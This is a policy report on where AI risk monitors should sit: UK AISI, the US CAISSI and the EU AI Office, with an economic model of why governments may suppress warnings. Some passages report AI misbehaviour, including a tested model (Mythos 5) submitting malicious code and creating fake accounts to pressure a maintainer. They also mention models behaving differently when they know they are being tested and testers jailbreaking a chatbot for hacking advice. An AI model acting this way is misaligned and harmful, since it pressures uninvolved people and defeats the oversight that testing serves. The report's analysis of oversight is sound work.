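# Independent versus government-housed bodies for monitoring AI risk

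## What an AI risk monitor does and where it can be placed

An AI risk monitor is a body that tests advanced AI systems, collects incident reports, assesses the danger and reports its findings. Some monitors also have the power to act on their findings, but many do not. The two best-known public monitors are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. Both are inside government departments. For nuclear power, food safety, air accidents and public finance, legislatures have often given the work to bodies that ministers cannot direct, or cannot easily direct. People disagree about whether AI monitoring should be set up the same way.

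Suppose a public tester gets a new model a few weeks before launch and finds that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The government wants the launch to go ahead, perhaps because ministers have promised growth from AI. The tester's director knows about the finding, and the developer probably does too. If the tester is part of a government department, the minister can find out the same day and then decide whether the legislature, allied governments or the people who defend hospital networks learn of it.

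The AI Security Institute (AISI), a body under a British minister, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. It reports that the two OpenAI models broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. In Washington, similar findings have remained unpublished. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2026 that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while a new executive order took effect. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to release the research where possible. In November the center was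 still publishing nothing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Withholding a model from a monitor can also prevent a finding from being made at all. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from AISI until American officials had looked at them. The stated reason, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners. That may well be a good reason, but AISI would have no test results to publish until it received the models.

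Governments do not always favour release. In June 2026 the same administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT 5.6 to a small number of approved partners. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) cited an internal memo in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described officials approving access customer by customer. Secrecy matters here too, because people denied access to a model cannot contest a finding they have never read, and outsiders cannot tell whether a restriction is sound or an overreaction.

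### Five jobs that share a name

People who argue about where to place an AI risk monitor often have different work in mind: testing models, collecting incident reports, investigating accidents, advising on risk, or issuing orders. A single body can do all of these, but each task requires different things from the institutions around it.

Testing means giving a model tasks to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Much of the argument concerns pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its release. The AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) listed its methods: automated question sets, red-teaming (experts trying to break a model's safeguards), studies of how much more a model helps a bad actor than a web search would, and trials of AI agents that plan and act by themselves. Some of this testing belongs close to the state. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*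 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), AISI's founding paper, argued that only governments can test for national-security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. AISI built its recent cyber tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The need for classified information is a weaker reason to house a monitor in government than it seems, because some risks can be studied without a security clearance. In one of AISI's early studies, a model advising a teenager keen on French and history suggested a career in diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less so. A body can also hold secrets without answering to a minister. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, is independent by statute and handles classified material.

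Incident reporting depends on people coming forward. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's paper proposed a clear channel for academics and the public to report harms, and another for companies to disclose information about their systems. It also noted that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what firms tell each other, so a trusted intermediary could be useful. An engineer deciding whether to report a near miss will care more about how independent the collector is from the body that issues fines than about how independent it is from ministers. American aviation addresses this by having NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect their confidential safety reports, while the Federal Aviation Administration handles enforcement.

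An accident investigator reconstructs what went wrong, and may have to find fault with the developer, the regulator or the tester. In July 2026, models being tested at the AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people who had no part in the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, but AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the episode as serious. Anthropic also did its own analysis. But AISI had given the models internet access to measure their full abilities, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* explains, and an outside investigator would want to ask whether that was reasonable. An accident investigator therefore needs to be independent of the tester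 too, wherever the tester is housed.

Advisory work is harder to place. An adviser inside a department hears of decisions while they are still open and can change them informally. But the adviser's evidence may embarrass the people they work for, and the public seldom sees the advice. A statutory adviser who publishes gives up some of that early influence to avoid these problems, so a government might reasonably want both kinds of adviser.

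A monitor could also have the power to order companies to hold back, fix or withdraw a model, which would make it a regulator. Companies subject to such orders will expect a hearing and an appeal, and voters will expect somebody to blame. AISI disclaimed this role from the start. It does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper, opposed giving AISI regulatory powers even if it became independent, on the ground that it would lose the trust of industry. This reasoning is sound as long as companies hand over models voluntarily, as they still did in Britain in August 2026, because a company has less reason to volunteer a model to a body that can ban it. Most of the argument no longer applies once a law compels access.

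One body can do all these jobs. The US road safety agency, part of the Department of Transportation, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the national standards. But crash testing is a mature form of measurement, while the AI Safety Institute conceded in 2024 that its own field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". A regulator that relied on its own immature tests would have a strong motive to defend them.

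### The possible homes, by distance from ministers

The British Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* offers the useful rule that the type of body should depend on how much freedom from ministerial control its work requires.

A departmental unit is the type of monitor closest to government. It has no legal existence of its own, its staff work for the minister, and the minister can rename it, redirect it or close it. AISI is an example, as it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A unit in a president's office is just as close to government. In this report, "government-housed body" means either kind of unit.

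An executive agency has its own name and management but, according to the Cabinet Office's *Public bodies*, legally remains part of its department. One example is the Met Office, which forecasts Britain's weather and warns of storms. It shows that a warning body can work well under a minister who has little to gain from suppressing its warnings.

An independent statutory body is further from ministerial control. An act of the legislature creates it and sets its duties, and it has some protection from ministerial direction. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees safety at work, is one example, though a sponsoring department still funds it and answers for it in Parliament. It is officially a "non-departmental public body", a class that the Institute for Government ranks as more independent of ministers than executive agencies. Official British labels are only a rough guide, however,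 since the Food Standards Agency and the tax authority are both "non-ministerial departments".

A body within the legislature answers to legislators, whose task is to question the government. The standard American example is the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress.

An industry can also fund its own overseer under public supervision, called a self-regulatory organisation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for example, writes and enforces rules for American brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

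The last type is the private evaluator, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents and worked with AISI on its first public demonstrations. Ministers cannot tell a private evaluator what to write, but its independence from AI companies is a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on the companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select.

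### Independent of whom, and on paper or in practice

Formal independence is the protection a body has in law, such as fixed terms, a budget line, and limits on dismissal. One such limit is for-cause removal, which means an official can be dismissed only for stated reasons like neglect of duty. Actual independence is how far the body decides and publishes without interference in practice. Bodies that have one often have the other, but not always.

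AISI has very little formal independence, but it still published the Zero Energy result. That is weak evidence of freedom in practice, because the models were American, British ministers may have had no objection, and a freedom that rests on a minister's tolerance can end when the minister changes. Non-departmental public bodies operate at arm's length from ministers, but the minister still appoints their board members and sets their policy framework, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 12 Additional Material*, a textbook supplement. Under the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*, Cabinet Office and Treasury ministers must also approve a fully costed business case for any new arm's-length body in Britain, and the document warns applicants not to assume success. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British government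 unit, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute's paper judges that this made it less effective.

The word "independent" is also ambiguous, because it can mean independent of government or independent of industry. The AI Safety Institute called itself "an independent evaluator" in the same document that described it as part of a department. The two descriptions are consistent if "independent" is read in light of the institute's founding paper, which promised evaluation free of commercial pressure. Similarly, the Associated Press calls CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department in the same sentence that says its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

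Making a tester more independent of government can make it less independent of industry, and vice versa. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of safety testing, as other regulated sectors have. Such money would reduce the Treasury's influence over a tester but increase the companies' influence. The institute also wanted to limit political control over AISI, partly to preserve a productive relationship with industry. Readers who worry about capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees, will find that reason less reassuring than the institute intended. A minister's backing can also help a small tester stand up to a very large company.

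But distance from government does not always come at the expense of distance from industry. Some critics of CAISSI's new reporting line fear that the White House will mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. If they are right, industry influences the center through the government, and more distance from government would also mean more distance from industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

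### The parts from which independence is built

Legislators and ministers decide each part of a body's independence separately, since a statute cannot make the body independent just by declaring it so. An unwelcome finding can be held up at any of these parts.

| Part | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Which systems and risks the body examines, and who can change that |
| Appointment and removal | Who leads the body, and whether an unwelcome finding can cost that person the job |
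| Money and staff | How much the body can do, and whom it must please to keep doing it |
| Access | Whether the body gets the model, when, with which safeguards switched off, and who can refuse |
| Publication | Who decides that a finding goes out, when, and with what removed |
| Duty on others to respond | Whether those who receive a finding may ignore it, or must comply or explain, meaning follow it or give public reasons for not doing so |
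| Accountability | Who can question, audit and correct the body when it is wrong |

Several of these have already come up at the American center. The Commerce Secretary changed its mandate by announcement in June 2025, when he unveiled plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into a "pro-innovation" center (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). On appointments, a member of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department asking for the justification for the White House's reported ousting of two of the center's leaders (Khanna, 2026).

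Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose Parliament had given AISI's director a fixed term, a ten-year budget and a legal right to publish. Those protections would not have secured its access to the companies' models. The White House could still have made its request in September 2026, and the companies could still have agreed to it, because they are American and AISI tests their models with their consent.

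Publication policies usually fall somewhere between full openness and suppression. AISI's stated policy in 2024 was to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information, and to keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. These are respectable reasons to withhold information, but a minister who wanted to suppress a finding would cite the same ones, so it matters a lot who applies them and whether anyone can check.

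Accountability applies to the rules of testing as much as to the results. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents. An independent body could be just as secretive about its methods, and a minister questioned about this in the legislature could reply that the body had made the choice itself.

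## The AI testing bodies that governments have set up

The United States, Britain and the European Union each run a public monitor for advanced AI within the executive branch. No legislature created any of them as a separate body with its own protected head and budget, though the European one draws its powers from a statute. All three are new. In about three years, the American monitor has had three names, the British one has had two names and sat in two departments, and the European one has only just become able to issue fines.

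### The United States: three names in three years

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI assigned the Commerce Department a list of tasks. To carry out some of them, the department founded the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly did not need Senate confirmation and had no fixed term. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Kelly left a few weeks later.

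In that first period the institute did publish findings about American models, although its legal basis was as weak then as it is now. It and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and released the results in November and December 2024.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In a statement on the Commerce Department's website, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The complaint was odd, because the institute had only ever issued voluntary guidance. Under the new mandate, the center became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and was still expected to look for weaknesses in American and foreign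 systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same role under the center's present name, in which "SI" replaces "AI". The change followed an executive order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that told the whole executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence".

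#### Who runs the center

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, then dropped him within days. Accounts of his departure differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still onboarding when the department chose someone else. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had asked him to resign. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that he was hired and then fired.

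Khanna, the member of Congress who asked the department to justify the removal, wrote that Burns had been in the job for four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared it a supply-chain risk. Khanna's explanation is plausible. The department could have made a respectable public case for caution about a director who had just left one of the companies the center tests, but it has said only that it decided to go in a different direction.

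The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the spokesman who announced it in April had simply called Fall the center's next director. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, became the center's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but in November the Associated Press found Raman still doing both jobs.

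Any organisation can have a bad run of appointments, but the department needed nobody's agreement to drop Burns, did not have to give reasons, and had no deadline for filling the vacancy.

#### What the center still publishes

On 5 May 2026, while Fall was director, the center announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presented the agreements as an expansion of the center's work with leading laboratories. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed details of the agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link led first to an error message and then to the center's home page.

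The reported order to pause public reports came a month later. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, as Gizmodo relayed them, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind it. They described a dispute over which body should do the work, as well as over secrecy. Trump had just signed an executive order on AI and security, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work that the center was already doing. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, wrote that the executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but wanted the center to work beside it and keep publishing.

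NIST's website shows that the center has published some research since news of the order, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than five weeks after that news. It rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download) at the time of its release. The center judged the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It also found that the model's safeguards would not stop it from helping to develop cyberattack tools. Later postings on NIST's site include an item on the next Chinese model, GLM-5.3; one on a joint exercise with the British institute; and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. A draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a bad actor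 is open for comment until February 2027.

So the center still publishes methods and reports on Chinese models, and the two models named in the later postings are both Chinese. An administration that wants American companies to win has an obvious reason to prefer this pattern. It also has an innocent explanation. Anybody can download Z.ai's models, so a report on them needs no company's consent and exposes no trade secrets, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might harm its maker and help attackers. Outsiders cannot tell which reason counted for more. Khanna complained that even on Chinese models the center had gone quiet about propaganda and censorship, and the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only capabilities, safeguards and security.

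#### Money and the move towards the White House

The center receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources. It also reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, suggested close to $100 million a year. Congress sets the center's funding, so it is partly responsible for the shortage, and it could underfund an independent body just as easily.

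On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. The three would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. If so, the White House was already helping to run the center in the month the department dropped Burns.

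The administration's reason was coordination. A White House official, whom The Information did not name, said that problems in working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. This is a serious argument, because a finding about an unreleased model may be useful for only a few weeks and loses most of its value if the president hears of it late.

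The critics' fear of muted findings has some basis in the choice of supervisors, since Cairncross would now oversee the center whose reports he reportedly helped to stop. But no published account describes the White House rewriting a finding. The move itself is also thinly sourced. The Information cited unnamed officials about a plan, and the Associated Press relied on two anonymous former officials for its account of informal reporting. Neither article establishes that the three officials have formally changed jobs.

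### Britain: more money, more publication, no statute

The British institute began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The government set up a £100 million taskforce in 2023, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. This took well under a year, which would have been hard to manage through an act of Parliament. Hogarth, who still chairs the institute, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

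Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on freedom of speech. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. Some people read the new name as a retreat from worries about AI escaping human control. But in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told Parliament that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute has continued to study whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

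AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, according to The New York Times. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year, so the £360 million must cover several years. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service, but many recruits still gave up far larger packages at AI companies.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in his first week. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". Ball (2026), in *Burnham's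 First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the changes had spread technology policy across government and that the first experts to comment were divided over them. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, about three months before the American plan to bring its counterpart closer to the president.

Ministers have also given testing and policy jobs to the same person. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung then stepped back from both posts to become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked Leung both for building the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones", the areas that the government has set aside for data centres.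 An adviser with two such jobs can take a worrying result straight to the prime minister, but also has a stake in the success of a policy that the result might disrupt.

The director has also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, and Henry de Zoete was director by September. Nobody has reported a forced departure.

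In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the parliamentary committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and then received a date when its members would be away. The delay may simply have been due to confusion, because Burnham was breaking up AISI's department in the same weeks. Byrne sent a copy of the complaint to the minister for AI, who sits in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

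#### Findings that companies would not have chosen

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In the spring of 2026, its testers took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. A 2025 AISI study found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, a result that companies selling chatbots would not want publicized.

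A finding that safeguards fail is better evidence of a testing body's courage than a finding about a model's raw ability, because it points to a fault in the product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it held back from the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited them widely. But Anthropic was already saying publicly that Mythos was dangerous, so a government test that confirmed the model's power was not bad for the company.

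AISI gives the companies some protection. It takes problems to the developer, which tries to fix them, and the two sides then test again. This makes the models safer and keeps the companies willing to cooperate. AISI also keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and parts of government. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what proportion of the unwelcome findings gets published, even if they can list some that were.

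AISI's closeness to ministers has probably helped its warnings reach more people. On 15 April 2026, in the same month as the Mythos tests, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models could do hacking work that once needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). A letter from ministers gets more attention in a boardroom than a technical report does. In November, the prime minister's office published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent Burnham the day before, but AISI has no legal right to insist that a prime minister publish its advice.

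Friendly ministers cannot guarantee access to models, either. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### The European Union: legal powers inside the Commission

Unlike the other two bodies, the European AI Office is backed by a law that companies must obey, but it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission set it up within its directorate-general for digital policy by a decision of January 2024. The EU's AI Act, passed later that year, defines the office as a function of the Commission. The Act gives the Commission the sole power to supervise general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and the Commission does this through the office. As adopted, the Act allowed the Commission to enforce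 its rules on these models with fines from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission chooses the head of its AI Office the way it fills its other senior posts, and it funds the office from its own budget. The first director, Lucilla Sioli, was already a director in the same part of the Commission. In May 2024 the Commission announced plans for a staff of more than 140, with one unit for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, and others for research excellence and innovation. Officials who help European AI grow therefore share a director with officials who check the most powerful models for danger.

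So far, the office has mostly published rules and guidance. The best known is a code of practice for general-purpose models, released in July 2025, which outside experts drafted under the office's supervision. It sets out how developers of the most powerful models should assess and limit severe risks. The code therefore helps others to monitor, but unlike AISI's reports, it does not describe how a named model behaved.

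The Act provides some independence through a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, whom the Commission selects for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests, and take no instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. The panel has the unusual power to send the AI Office a reasoned warning, called a "qualified alert", if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The article that creates the alert has no provision for making it public, so if the Commission ignored an alert, the panel would have no formal way to tell voters.

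The Act sets a stricter standard of independence for national authorities than for the Commission's AI Office. Each member state must name authorities to enforce the rules on AI products, and Article 70 requires those authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Act has no equivalent clause protecting the AI Office from the commissioner above it. The national standard is still weaker than the one in the EU's data protection law, which requires "complete independence" of national privacy regulators and forbids them to take instructions from anybody. The AI Act does not clearly rule out an authority inside a ministry.

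The EU treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from any government, so the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is better protected from the German or French government than AISI is from the British government. The Commission is also less exposed to elections, although the European Parliament can dismiss it as a whole. But the Commission has its own policies for AI growth and its own trade disputes with the United States, and the treaties do not protect the office from those.

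### Four other national institutes

Smaller countries have mostly followed the British example and put their institutes in a ministry or in an agency that a ministry oversees.

| Country | Institute and start | Where it sits | Legal footing | Money or role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | The agency has a statute, but the institute began as a government decision | Publishes guidance and some model tests |
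| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | The federal industry department | Government decision | C$50 million over five years, with part of the research run through CIFAR, a research organisation |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | A state-funded electronics research institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute | Research and testing |
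| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025, opened 2026 | The federal industry department | Government decision | A$29.9 million at launch |

South Korea has gone furthest in writing its institute into law, but the law permits rather than requires a minister to run one. Japan's institute has a layer of management between itself and the ministry. On 30 October 2026 it published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model also on the American center's list. The evaluation found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A small institute can run this kind of evaluation on a model that anyone can download, but it would need the developer's help to test the strongest American models before release.

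### How much does the housing explain?

None of these countries has an independent statutory body for testing AI, so the government-housed monitors can be compared only with each other and with their own past records. These comparisons do not support a simple rule that monitors inside government publish little. The American institute published tests of American models in 2024 under much the same legal arrangement as now. In 2026, AISI has published far more than its American counterpart, with no better protection in law.

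The American case shows how easily a government can change a testing body that it houses. The administration gave the center a new purpose, dropped its director and reportedly stopped a class of its reports, without first having to amend a law or defend itself at a hearing. Most of these steps would have been slower and more public if the center had been an independent body created by statute. They might still have been possible, because American presidents now claim wide powers to dismiss the heads of independent agencies too.

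Other causes could explain the difference between Washington and London. A center with $10 million and no permanent director would struggle to produce many reports, whatever its legal form. Models had also become more capable, so by 2026 a careless report might have helped an attacker, and an independent body would have had to keep secrets too. This second explanation is somewhat weaker because AISI faced the same danger with Mythos and still published within a week.

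The location of the companies probably matters more. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and the US government wants them to beat China. A bad result for OpenAI or Anthropic is awkward for an American president but matters very little to a British prime minister. AISI's findings on Google's Gemini affect British interests more directly, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but they concerned a fault that every leading model shared. The harder case would be a result that threatened a British policy, such as a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office was about to roll out across the civil service. AISI now sits in the department responsible for that rollout. No dispute of this kind has become public, but if a minister had stopped such a report, the public would probably not have heard about it.

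## Why a government may understate risks it is responsible for

A minister who blocks a damaging report on AI that the government has promoted or bought may simply want to avoid blame. Finance ministries face a similar temptation when they forecast their own budgets, and their forecasts tend to be too optimistic. The strongest theoretical argument for independence, however, is that even a government that wants only what is good for its citizens can do better by giving up some control.

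The argument comes from the economics of central banks. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the moment can get worse results than one that commits to a rule in advance. People act on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, the government ignores how its choice affects those expectations. This is a commitment problem, in which a government cannot make a promise credible because it will later gain by breaking it.

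One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government says it will not pay for dams there, but people know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it best to protect them. They build anyway, and the army engineers then build the dams. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the pair's Nobel prize, works through a tax version. Once people have saved, a tax on those savings can no longer discourage them from saving, so the government is tempted to take everything. People foresee this, so they save nothing.

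The same problem gives engineers a reason not to report AI incidents to a body that can fine them. The body may sincerely promise leniency, but once it learns of a serious failure, it has a good reason to punish somebody.

### The inflation model

Suppose a government chooses inflation to make this loss as small as possible:

π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Inflation above expectations makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more, and output rises by b for each point of unexpected inflation. The government would like output to be k per cent above its normal level, and λ is how much it cares about output compared with inflation.

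The government chooses π after people have fixed πᵉ. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0. People who understand the government's aims expect exactly what it will do, so πᵉ equals π. The country therefore gets inflation of π = λbk and no extra output.

With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 2, inflation settles at 1 point. If people expected zero inflation, the government would choose 0.67 and cause a small boom. Once people expect 0.67, its best choice is 0.89, and both expected and actual inflation keep rising until they reach 1. The loss is then 3, compared with 2 if the government could have bound itself to zero inflation. Announcing zero inflation does not help if nobody believes it. If the government delivered zero while people expected 1, output would fall a point below normal and the loss would rise to 4.5.

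In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (2019, reprinted from 1983), Barro and Gordon used this reasoning to explain why governments kept producing more inflation than they wanted. Their explanation holds even if ministers are sensible and voters are hard to fool.

### Reputation, rules and delegation

Concern for its reputation might restrain a government that is tempted to understate risks. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) found that repeated dealings with the public can partly replace a formal rule. The result is a weighted average of the good outcome under a rule and the bad one without it, and it moves towards the bad one when the policymaker cares less about the future. This suggests that reputation is a weak safeguard when the responsible minister may change jobs within a year.

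Kydland and Prescott recommended rules. A law could fix the policy in advance and make it slow to change. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that any workable rule has to be simple, and simple rules are poorly suited to events that nobody foresaw.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving control of monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the government above appoints a central banker with λ = 0.1, inflation falls from 1 point to 0.2. Measured with society's own λ of 0.5, the loss is 2.04, only slightly more than it would be under a perfectly kept promise.

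Delegation has a drawback, because the central banker will also do less in an emergency. Suppose a sudden shock would cut output by 3 points. In the same model, the government would add 1 point of inflation, leaving output down by 2. The central banker would add only about a quarter of a point, leaving output down by 2.7. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and so still takes output into account.

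### What silence is worth when a minister can block warnings

The same problem can arise with warnings about AI. A government promises to publish whatever its testers find, and companies build data centres and hospitals sign contracts relying on that promise. When the testers find a serious problem, publishing it will do immediate damage, and telling only the developer may seem kinder to everyone. Hospitals can foresee this, so when the government publishes no warning, they have reason to doubt that the testers found nothing wrong.

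The counterpart of k is the amount of AI use the government wants beyond what well-informed people would choose. If k is zero in the inflation model, there is no excess inflation. Similarly, a government with no stake in an AI model has little reason to hide that model's faults, which would help to explain why reports on foreign models are published more easily than reports on domestic ones. A government that wants less AI use than its citizens do, or wants new security powers, would be tempted to exaggerate the danger.

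An invented example shows how much control over warnings can matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a monitor that is free to speak warns the public about 180 of them and never raises a false alarm. It is silent about the other 820 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so a model without a warning has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If a minister suppresses half the warnings, the public hears nothing about 910 models, of which 110 are dangerous, and that chance rises to about 12%.

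| Monitor | Dangerous models with a public warning | Dangerous models without one | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of dangers, free to warn | 180 | 20 | 2.4% |
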